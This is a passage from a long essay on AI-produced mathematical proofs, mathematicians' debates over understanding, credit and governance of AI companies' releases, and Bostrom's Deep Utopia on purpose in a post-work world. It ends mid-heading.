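Thurston's essay is one reason to doubt this, since he wrote it more than thirty years before machines had overtaken any mathematician. He was thinking partly of the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied, and Thurston thought this was mostly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted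 it.

Mathematicians' choice of work also shows that they value more than adding to the list of known truths. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that they routinely look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. A second proof may connect two fields or make a mysterious result understandable.

The cynics have a better case about rewards. Buzzard imagines that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to the people who proved the hardest theorems. Thurston himself described explaining and teaching as "non-credit-producing" activities. A profession that valued understanding so highly was careless to give its jobs and medals mainly for proving theorems.

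Buzzard replies that experts always knew that the prize-winning theorems brought new understanding with them. If so, the profession rarely had to choose between theorems and understanding, which makes the carelessness easier to forgive. It also means that individual mathematicians seldom had to find out which they cared about more, though the student with the lemma has now had to.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

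Tao warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Such a proof, by Alpöge, appeared three months later. Torres reports that he released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

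Enayat recalls a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999. In it, anyone can type a mathematical statement into a machine called PYTHIAGORA, which immediately answers "true" or "false". If proofs were only a way of finding out what is true, mathematicians could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought giving up proofs would be a great mistake, because much of what mathematicians know consists of the methods and connections they find in them.

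For most mathematicians, the Riemann proof was at first hardly more informative than PYTHIAGORA. They still gained a good deal from it, because over the years they had proved many theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They could now drop that condition without having to understand the proof.

But understanding comes in degrees, and some of it came quickly. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts. Strictly, the hypothesis is about the zeros of a function called the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. It says that all the interesting ones lie on a single vertical line. The first part of the proof shows that a certain sum over the primes stays below a bound of roughly √x throughout long stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes. The second shows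 that a zero to the right of the line would contradict this bound, so there are none there. The third uses a mirror symmetry of the zeta function, by which any zero to the left of the line would have a partner on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Specialists know the methods in the second and third parts well. They can already see why the ceiling implies the hypothesis, but not yet why there is a ceiling. To establish the ceiling, the proof uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that carry a function with certain symmetries to a different setting. For the primes up to a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement in which Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length. Alpöge expects it to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

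It is too early to say how much people will learn from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks it may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares it to Deep Blue, which won by searching further than any person could, and notes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and bases the comparison on an automatic analysis of the proof's code. But if the comparison is right, there may be no short explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

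Machine checking can also give people false confidence that they understand why a theorem is true. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Someone who studied the written proof would be right that the theorem is true, but the Lean check would not guarantee that the reasons they had learned were correct.

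### Ideas that fit human minds

Venkatesh, who wrote his essay before these results, cares less about who proves the theorems than about the concepts people use to think about them. One of his examples is a problem about two unknown whole numbers, a and b, that he and DeepMind's program AlphaProof each solved. Both used modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number matters, as with the hours on a clock. Venkatesh chose a prime as the fixed number, while AlphaProof chose ab + 1, which is usually not prime.

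People have a reason to prefer primes, which is that a prime lets them reuse most of the algebra they learned at school. If the fixed number is 7, 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so multiplying by 5 is the same as dividing by 3. If the fixed number is 12, 3 × 4 leaves a remainder of 0, so division by 3 doesn't work. Venkatesh concludes that this concept is prominent in mathematics because it suits human psychology. A program with different limits on time and memory has no particular reason to favour it.

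Venkatesh expects concepts and machines to compete, because both save people effort. In one paper, he and a co-author built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says they would not have built it if a machine could have found the sign.

This is a more serious problem for Thurston's view than the charge of moving the goalposts. People have developed many of their best ideas because they needed to solve a problem and couldn't do it by brute force. If machines remove that need, people who value understanding will have to pursue it deliberately, like office workers who go to the gym because their jobs require little physical effort. Some will, but probably fewer than when the work required it.

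Venkatesh also takes up Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". For example, if you teach someone what a right angle is, they may forget it, but they are unlikely to remember it slightly wrong. On this definition, communication between minds is part of mathematics.

The 17 million lines of code are a proof, even though nobody has taken them in. They settled a question that mathematicians had been asking since 1859, and people are entitled to rely on the answer. The preceding argument seems to imply that the code is not yet mathematics, and Tao similarly would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Both views go a little too far. People's understanding is still incomplete, which is a good reason to keep working on the proof.

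Venkatesh thinks machines may lead people to rewrite their concepts so thoroughly that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand one another. Algebraists already changed their language several times in the twentieth century, and in 1944 André Weil feared that mathematicians would lose their common language, as at Babel. A value conservative could regret each of those changes a little. But mathematicians made them to improve their own thinking, whereas they may make the next one mainly to communicate with machines.

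### If machines explain better too

On Tao's argument, people have plenty to do in the later stages, but within ten days of the Riemann proof, AI was working on those too. McBurnett describes several projects. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, a fifty-eighth of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University and Claude wrote a readable 73-page account that lists the steps they still take on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to families of other number systems, although its result depends for now on three published theorems.

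AI also helped with refereeing. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

McBurnett admires Tao's essay but is more hopeful than Tao about AI's part in this work, and cites Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who go further than Tao. They imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people, and mathematicians interpreting it. Etingof has been a part-time consultant for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

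Tao expected AI to get better at explaining, but not to contribute much to finding a result's right proof. One proof shrank by 98% in ten days, which is some evidence against him, although shorter code does not necessarily contain a clearer idea. Tao has underestimated AI before. Zador recalls him saying on a podcast in October that AI could not touch the Riemann hypothesis, and suggesting that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Tao's advice about where people will still be needed depends on such forecasts, though his argument about goals does not.

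If machines became better than any human teacher at explaining mathematics, people would understand more of it than ever, which was Thurston's measure of success, but they would owe that understanding to machines. Mathematicians who had switched from proving theorems to explaining them in order to stay useful would have to find another role.

People would still have to understand the mathematics themselves, and a perfect explanation might make that harder by removing the struggle. Tao learned Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling with difficult papers. In trials by Grace Liu and colleagues, people were more likely to give up after AI help. A good machine teacher could hold back the answer and let its pupils struggle, as good human teachers do. But only pupils who already wanted to understand would choose that teacher over one that gave them the answer.

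Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that if humans are to keep control of their destiny, education will matter even more as AI becomes more powerful. This is a strong practical reason to teach mathematics widely, but it hardly requires anyone to understand theta lifts. Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof also weakens the usual practical argument for deep understanding, that people need it to get the next result. Much of the case for understanding such a proof must therefore be that understanding it is valuable in itself.

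### Understanding what a machine discovered

Someone who went into mathematics to discover things may accept all of this and still feel cheated. Lederman, as a philosopher, expects to feel this way, and many mathematicians probably do too. An essay in Boston Review calls mathematical research a "free creative art", a phrase it borrows from Henri Poincaré, and one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour. Such work is the worker's own in a way that most paid work is not. Reading a machine's proof can be rewarding, but it is not obviously work of that kind.

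Etingof and Gerovitch blame part of the distress on an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and a theorem gives its authors a lasting claim to fame. They imagine a city that uses gold as money. Strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and once gold is plentiful there is little point in fighting over it. The comparison works well for fame, which depends on scarcity, but less well for the pleasure of finding something out, which people can enjoy without any reward.

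McBurnett's essay also quotes the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, who turned 100 in September and preferred to speak of the pleasure of "watching mathematics move forward". His attitude is attractive, but he won a Fields Medal at 27 and has a lifetime of discoveries to look back on, so he cannot tell a 25-year-old student what it is like to only watch.

Alpöge has recent experience of both. He combined two ideas and found the right setting for them, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He describes the proof as the loss of a guiding light, since the hypothesis had given number theorists a direction for 150 years. He also writes of awe, and hopes that everyone who loves mathematics will be able to share what he felt. This is good evidence that following a machine's discovery can be a joy. But Alpöge works for the company that built Claude, and he will always have the credit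 for proving the Riemann hypothesis with it.

The PhD student had no such compensation. ChatGPT had supplied a proof of the lemma, and the student could presumably read and understand it. This would have been good news if the student had wanted only to understand. Thurston was describing what mathematicians achieve together, and a person can agree with his essay and still have wanted to find the lemma themselves.

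Mathematicians who turn from proving theorems to understanding them can still discover some things. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. Whoever finds a short reason why the Riemann hypothesis is true will have discovered something that nobody knew in November 2026, even though everybody knew the theorem. Machines are also looking for simpler proofs, so people who want to be first have no safer prospects there than anywhere else, but people who mainly want to know the reason have much more to look forward to.

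Many mathematicians still seem to care about a problem that they can no longer hope to be the first to solve. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But it was the most famous problem in mathematics, and few of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October are likely to draw a crowd that size.

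## Mathematicians, AI companies and the authority to decide

Two weeks before OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, it told mathematicians that it already had many of them, but did not say what they were. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement dated 21 September, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, in addition to Navier–Stokes. The problems came from most areas of mathematics, and the pace had surprised even OpenAI's mathematicians.

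A doctoral student who read this could not tell whether their thesis problem was among the hundred, and neither could their supervisor. Nobody outside the company could check the proofs or build on them. OpenAI had changed which problems made sense for other people to work on, and they had no say in what the company would do next.

### An advisory group that companies can ignore

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has nine members, including the Fields Medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

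Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, acknowledges that the group's nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that companies can ignore their advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who had complained about how companies published results could hardly refuse to say how to do it better. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested, and that mathematicians might do better to organise themselves.

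AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which other researchers cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that continue anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way, with peer review and talks. If nobody understands it, the company should still release it as soon as possible. The company should also search the literature for earlier work to cite, get a model to write a readable version, and have a computer check the proof where practical. It should disclose the prompts, the time taken, the cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

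The group also thinks companies should help pay for the work of understanding their results. Existing non-profit institutions would decide how to spend the money, because the members want human understanding to remain "organic and community led".

It is consistent to ask a company not to look for results, but to release them quickly if it finds any. Parents give this kind of advice when they tell a teenager not to drink, but to ring for a lift home if they do. Once a company has an answer, keeping it secret wastes the time of everyone still working on the problem.

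The group says that a "clear plurality" of respondents, meaning the largest share but not necessarily more than half, supported the recommendations. The survey asked how companies should release results, so it is weaker evidence about whether mathematicians want companies to stop looking for results.

### What the companies did

OpenAI released its results on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers fell into 372 groups, slightly fewer than the 377 results in another count. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one problem in eleven. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use.

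OpenAI followed much of the group's advice. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published statistics on the problems it had tried, estimates of the computing it had used and computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences, but did not say who would choose them. It summarised the model's reasoning for only ten results. The group had asked for the papers to go in a repository that no AI company controlled, but OpenAI put them in its own and said it was still exploring alternatives.

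OpenAI did not agree to stop. It argued that testing its internal models on mathematics would help it develop better tools for scientists sooner. This is a serious reason, because the only way to find out how good a research tool is is to try it on research. OpenAI could use problems like First Proof's, but those are scarce, and they cannot show whether a model can do what people have failed to do. Still, a company could learn a lot from a few dozen open problems, and it is less clear why OpenAI needed 4,000.

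Anthropic also followed the advice only in part in November, when it released the Riemann proof as code without a readable paper.

The group's main request concerned only proprietary models. OpenAI could have met it by releasing the model before testing it, and whoever prompted the model first might then have used it to solve hundreds of problems. That would have been fairer to other researchers and let them examine the system behind the proofs, but it would not have helped anyone who had hoped to solve one of those problems by thinking about it.

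### Declarations and pledges

Mathematicians had begun to organise before this dispute. After a conference at Leiden in September 2025, sixteen researchers spent eight months drafting principles and consulting colleagues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) leaves mathematicians free to decide whether to use AI, but asks those who do to disclose it, credit earlier work and take responsibility for every error. It also warns that AI companies' money and machines might lead mathematicians, who have long chosen their own questions, to prefer those that AI can answer. It therefore calls for publicly funded computing and for research laboratories independent of industry. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,440 names.

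Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists (2026) took about a week to respond to the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they argued that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve them to understand something. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. The signatories proposed no rules, but wrote that the outcome would depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". Hairer, who signed the statement, reported on 22 September that nearly 8,000 people had endorsed it and that OpenAI's approach to mathematicians had been a response to it.

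In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but thinks the letter could suggest that people who mainly want to solve problems, as he does, have the wrong attitude. He also fears that mathematicians will become bitterly divided.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its formation the day after the medalists' statement, and its members have gone further than either document. They publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. They can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose questions without prompting AI. Early in October, the Association's *Members* page listed 808 people, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent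 l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). In the Association's *Statements* (2026), its communications group called OpenAI's release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with companies, which members of the Association have promised to avoid. Much as Tao does, it recommends giving less credit for being first, especially if AI could have supplied the proof with little work, and more for explaining mathematics and asking good questions. It also recommends that a person who finds a proof independently get credit for the expertise gained, even if a machine has found one too. The report suggests that departments might let job applicants leave out their research plans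 until things settle down.

The advisory group hopes to improve what AI companies do by talking to them, while the Association favors a boycott. The group had some success with the October release, but the Association can point out that OpenAI cited the group's advice while ignoring its main request, much as Hairer had feared. A boycott, however, works only if the companies need mathematicians' help. The medalists argued in September that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them. Within three months, AI systems were not just finding proofs but also shortening and explaining them, so mathematicians may not keep this bargaining power.

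### Mathematicians' knowledge and their careers

Mathematicians know what is at stake in a way that outsiders do not, and they would be the first to notice the loss of the talks, failed simplifications and arguments over coffee that follow a solution. Someone who has never done research could easily know nothing of these and think that a problem is finished once it is solved.

Mathematicians also depend on the existing system for their jobs and reputations. The 25 medalists have won its highest honour, although they are much less likely than their students to lose their jobs. A conflict of interest is a reason to check what someone says, and often others can. For example, anyone can look up whether OpenAI's papers cite the work they depend on. The medalists' warning that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" is much harder to check, so their interest in the outcome matters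 more there.

The same caution applies to their critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that ideas of proof and understanding have changed many times, and that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks present standards are permanent. But mathematicians argued over those earlier changes and decided for themselves what to accept, so that history doesn't support letting companies decide for them.

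Even so, mathematicians disagree about what they want. The signatures, survey replies and pledges all came from people who chose to take part. They show that many mathematicians are alarmed, but they do not give anyone authority to speak for the rest.

### What a company is entitled to do

Nobody owns an open problem, so nobody needs permission to work on one. The Association complains of OpenAI's October release that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", but Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven without being asked to, and without any number theorist's permission. Besides, mathematicians chose the Millennium problems themselves and offered prizes for solving them, as the economist Joshua Gans (2026) notes in *The Mathematicians are struggling*.

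The complaint is stronger when a company releases hundreds of results at once. A child who fails to prove a theorem leaves no work for anyone else, and even a successful mathematician usually produces only a few papers a year and explains them. OpenAI left other people to read 722 papers. They could decline, but they could not go on treating the problems as open. The advisory group's case for making companies pay is similar to the case for making a factory help clean up a river it has polluted.

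If there is plenty of money for studying OpenAI's results and very little for anything else, mathematicians will study OpenAI's results, even if a charity awards the grants. The AI's output would then determine much of what they work on, which is the loss of autonomy that Alper and colleagues feared.

In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, one of the Leiden authors, says AI companies are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract investment. A commercial motive does not make a proof less valid or useful, but it gives companies a reason to announce results before anyone can explain them. It also leaves the companies with a poor claim to decide what counts as progress in mathematics.

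Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if we separate the decisions. Mathematicians can decide whom to hire, what to publish and what to admire, and they do not need OpenAI's consent to adopt the Harvard proposals. Anyone, including a company, can decide to look for a proof. But how a company releases the proof affects many other people, so the company owes them a hearing, and governments may reasonably set rules if it refuses.

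### Students and taxpayers

The medalists call students and ideas the profession's "most precious resources". Yet all nine members of the advisory group are established researchers, while the Association admits graduate students. Students will live with the outcome longest, and Alper and colleagues think the threats already disproportionately affect them and early-career mathematicians.

Students' interests differ. A student who wants to discover something unaided may wish that companies would leave some problems alone, while a student with only three years of funding may want the best model available. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best public models. A company with a stronger model of its own still has an advantage over them.

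Nobody can ask the students of 2050 what they want, and they may be content with whatever they find because people's preferences adapt. Today's mathematicians can at least try to leave them a choice by preserving the ability to do research without AI. Later students can decide to give up that ability, but if everyone has already lost it, they will find it as hard to recover as Damin.

Taxpayers fund much of this research and would gain from its applications. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) points out that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The public therefore has a strong claim to useful results and no obligation to wait so that mathematicians can enjoy finding them. It also has an interest in keeping some people who understand mathematics and do not work for an AI company. The Leiden authors tell governments "Don't believe the hype"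 and advise them to consult experts, including mathematicians. Governments should remember that these experts also have something to lose, but having only the companies to consult would be worse.

### Whether a community may delay a result

Alper and colleagues suggest that preserving the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". They are advising individual mathematicians choosing their tools, who would mostly delay their own work. Delaying an answer that other people could use needs a better justification.

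The length of the delay matters enormously. Let *b* again be what a result is worth for each year people have it. If a company takes two weeks to add citations and a readable explanation, the loss is about *b*/26. If it leaves the problem for people, who need another 50 years to solve it, the loss is 50*b*, or 1,300 times as much. The short delay is easy to defend for almost any result, particularly as the citations and explanation make the result easier to use, but the long delay would be indefensible for a result that led to a new drug.

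Many results are not urgently needed in the way a drug can be. One of those OpenAI announced in August was an example of a non-sofic group, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a vast, infinite structure that no finite representation can approximate. Probably no one urgently needed one. If *b* is close to zero, the pleasure and understanding that mathematicians would get from the search might be worth more than having the answer decades earlier. But people often cannot tell in advance which results will be useful, as the history of the theorem behind Google's search engine shows.

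Leaving a question unanswered is also morally different from hiding the answer. Mathematicians routinely leave questions alone and wrong nobody, but it would be terrible if they knew how to make a vaccine safer and kept quiet so that their students could enjoy working it out. A community could therefore reasonably ask companies to leave people a few problems with no obvious use, provided that anyone who already had an answer published it.

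Rock climbers have similar agreements. On some cliffs they do not drill bolts, because bolts would make the climbs too easy. Anyone with a drill could spoil a route for everybody else, but the custom survives because few people with drills want to break it. With mathematics, every company with a strong enough model would have to agree, and a company that broke the agreement would win headlines. The agreement would probably not last long unless governments enforced it.

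### Whether refusing AI can preserve the practice

Mathematicians can refuse to use AI without anyone's agreement, but refusing may be harder for a student than for someone established. Scholze, who refuses, has a Fields Medal and, as The Next Web notes, directs a research institute. A student who followed his example would compete for jobs with people who use AI, and Alper and colleagues warn that the system may put those who refuse at a disadvantage.

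Mathematicians who work without AI face a growing number of competitors who use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025, although many of these must have come from non-mathematicians. A mathematician could spend a year on a problem only for a colleague using AI to solve it first in an afternoon. A chess player who refuses a computer's help doesn't face this risk, because the rules forbid the opponent from using one too.

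How much mathematicians lose by refusing to use AI depends on what employers reward. A department that hires whoever has proved the most theorems will soon have no one who works without AI, even if everyone there regrets it. But people who have struggled through the mathematics themselves may do well if departments hire for the ability to explain a subject at a blackboard and answer hard questions about it. The Harvard report's recommendation to keep room for work without AI could therefore help members of the AI-free caucus more than their own pledge does.

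The caucus might still keep the practice alive on a small scale. Dahalo had only a few hundred speakers, and 654 mathematicians are enough to hold seminars, referee one another's papers and teach students. They would have to keep recruiting, just as speakers of a small language have to raise children in it. Recruiting would be easier if everyone were well provided for after an intelligence explosion, because young mathematicians could turn down AI without risking their livelihoods. But members who chose not to ask an AI whether a conjecture was true would probably still hear the answer from someone who had asked.

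## Deep Utopia and a world that needs no human effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which people have built superintelligent machines safely and use them well. The machines can do whatever people want done, and can even remake people's bodies and minds. Nobody needs to earn a living or bring up children. Bostrom calls this condition post-instrumental, because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

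In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People get up in the morning because they have rent to pay, and brush their teeth because they want to keep them. He asks what would give a life its shape if all such needs disappeared.

### When even exercise is unnecessary

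People would probably lose their jobs first. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy and thinks people could cope with it by learning to use their leisure well, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also called *Deep Utopia*. Many retired people already do. A retired teacher may spend her time on unpaid activities that still have a practical purpose, such as growing tomatoes to eat, walking to keep fit and learning Italian to talk to her son-in-law.

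In deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point too. Tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept, and a machine could put Italian into her brain without any study. Studying might be one of the last activities to become unnecessary. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says the machine would have to read billions or even trillions of connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there.

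Parenting is a harder case. In *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review of the book for Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis sets out the argument that if an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who did it themselves would always do some harm. Bostrom tells Bi that replacing a parent with a robot would destroy something valuable, even if the robot were better at everything and nobody noticed, because it would end the relationship between those two people. That is persuasive for a six-year-old who loves her father, but less so for a newborn, who hardly has a relationship with anyone yet. Parents who wanted to raise their baby themselves would have to argue that beginning such a relationship benefits the child enough to make up for their mistakes. That may well be true, but AI might be able to assess this more accurately than the parents.

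### Pleasure, beauty, tea and golf

Bostrom has five answers to people who fear that such a life would be empty, and each adds something that the previous one lacks.

The simplest good is pleasure. Machines could safely give people far more of it than any drug does now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise and feeling again the joy they felt at the birth of their first child. Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it might be the most important good in such a world.

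Many people would want the joy to be about something, so Bostrom adds what he calls experience texture, the thoughts and perceptions that come with a pleasure. A reader with the judgement of a great critic could spend a century on the world's best novels, and anyone who wanted to could understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. A very long life might exhaust these experiences. Bostrom suggests to Bi that people might save some of the mysteries for special occasions, like the last bottles of a rare champagne.

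People could also do things for their own sake. Alexander quotes Bostrom's example of drinking tea, where the 162,330th cup, on your two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as the one you had a century earlier. Walking a dog is similar, since a good walk yesterday doesn't make today's less worthwhile.

For people who want to strive and possibly fail, Bostrom recommends artificial purpose, the kind people get from games such as golf. Alexander doubts that sport could survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each could lift, a weightlifting contest would show only who had followed the training programme most obediently. Competitors could agree not to consult the computer, and prediction would spoil football less than weightlifting because football depends more on chance. But golfers in Bostrom's world could also have a perfect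 swing just by asking for one, so they would have to choose to be bad at the game.

### Purposes that come from other people

The golfer's success matters very little to anyone else. Bostrom thinks that if any purposes more natural than the golfer's remained, many would come from people's social and cultural ties. In the simplest case, Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. She then has a real purpose that no machine can achieve for her. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, gives the example of a wedding speech. A best man who reads out a speech written by an AI may disappoint the couple, even if it is funnier than anything he could have written.

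Traditions can create the same kind of purpose for a whole community. Bostrom argues that people would not be continuing certain traditions if they built robots to perform the rituals for them. For example, a machine can tend a lamp at a village shrine if the villagers only want it to burn all night, but not if they want each family to take a turn tending it.

Reasons like these can seem minor beside disease and injustice. Bostrom compares them to the stars, which are still there in the daytime but outshone by the sun. Once people had dealt with everything urgent, he thinks, they would notice quieter values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape, and would be right to care about them more. A sceptic could reply that people with nothing important left to do would persuade themselves that small things were important, which would be another adaptive preference.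 But many busy people already feel guilty about neglecting a parent's grave, and they can't have invented its importance to fill spare time they don't have.

### A fast, a grave and a promise

Jews who keep Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, go without food and drink for about 25 hours. As Alexander observes, nobody can build a robot to do this for them. A robot never eats, so it can't fast. But a machine that could alter brains could switch off a worshipper's hunger for the day. She would still go without food, but she might have missed the purpose of the fast, because the Bible tells people to afflict themselves on that day. Her community would have to decide whether her fast counted, as Crow people decided what could count as a coup.

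If they decided that it didn't, she would have to refuse an easier method, as a golfer does. But the golfer accepts the rules in order to play golf, while she accepts the hunger because she believes God requires it, or because her family has always kept the fast.

Her reason might no longer hold if superintelligent minds could work out which religion, if any, was true. Alexander points out that if none was, many believers would have no reason to continue. He thinks that if one was true and people knew exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church would mean no more to them than doing their taxes. This second worry seems exaggerated, since knowing for certain that your mother enjoys your visits does not turn them into a chore.

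A machine could keep a grandmother's grave cleaner than her family does, but if she wanted her descendants to remember her, as Alexander supposes, only they can do that. Their purpose is unusually secure because she can no longer change her mind. But nothing they do can please her now, so someone who thinks that people have duties only to the living will conclude that the family is really tending the grave for itself. If machines put an end to death, families would have no newly dead relatives to remember and would honour living grandmothers instead.

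Whether a machine can keep your promise to a friend depends on what the friend wanted. If you promised to help him move house, he probably wanted his furniture moved and will gladly let machines do it. If you promised to come to his first concert, a machine can't go in your place. But he can release you from that promise too, and might if he came to prefer other company. A friend told Greenberg that she still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. Bostrom accepts that AI companions may become more charming than many people.

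His defence therefore works only while people want some things from one another rather than from machines. One person can't sustain this alone, just as one speaker can't sustain a dialect. Someone who longed to be useful to their neighbours couldn't be if all the neighbours preferred machines.

### Purposes made to order

Alexander finds some of these purposes "a little gimmicky". For example, someone could pledge to be sad unless a friend climbed Everest, and have a machine make her sad if she couldn't make herself sad. The friend would then have to climb the mountain to spare her, and she could take satisfaction in having given him something to do. But she wants him to climb only so that he will have a reason to climb, and a kind friend would try to talk her out of the pledge. By contrast, a mother who would love to hear her son play the piano would want this even if he had plenty of other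 purposes.

Bostrom's defence is convincing for wishes like the mother's, which people would have anyway, but it is less clear that there would be enough of them to fill people's time. Most people's traditions take up only a few days a year, unlike a monk's observances, which can fill the day.

People may also make the mistake of taking up a tradition for the good it does them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described religion as a virtual-reality game in which people score points to reach heaven. John Danaher, who writes on law and the philosophy of technology, is deeply sceptical of religion himself, but he objects in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that believers think what they are doing is real and very important. The same objection applies to recommending Yom Kippur as a source of purpose. Someone who fasted only to have a purpose would be doing it for a reason few other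 worshippers shared, and might well find no purpose in it.

This is less of a problem for people who already belong to a tradition, and newcomers can come to care about the tradition itself. Someone may join a choir to meet people and within a year care mostly about the music. But they learn to care from singers who already do. If a tradition lapsed and bored people later revived it, they would have nobody to learn from. Hale said something similar about reviving Damin. Bostrom's defence would therefore work best for people who had kept their traditions going throughout the intelligence explosion.

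Other critics complain that Bostrom imagines people much like himself living in a world that would change them. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, observes that people in other cultures would have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or vast numbers of descendants, which Bostrom says little about. Davis thinks any humans who lived to see such a world would want to change. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) expects to feel very differently about purpose over a life lasting millions of years, and notes that some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to it.

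These critics are probably right about the distant future. But the first people to reach Bostrom's world might arrive with roughly today's values and would have to decide which to keep. A machine could remove the wish to be useful as easily as it could remove hunger. People who chose to lose that wish would no longer mind that they weren't needed, even though they still wouldn't be.

### Danaher's welcome for the end of work

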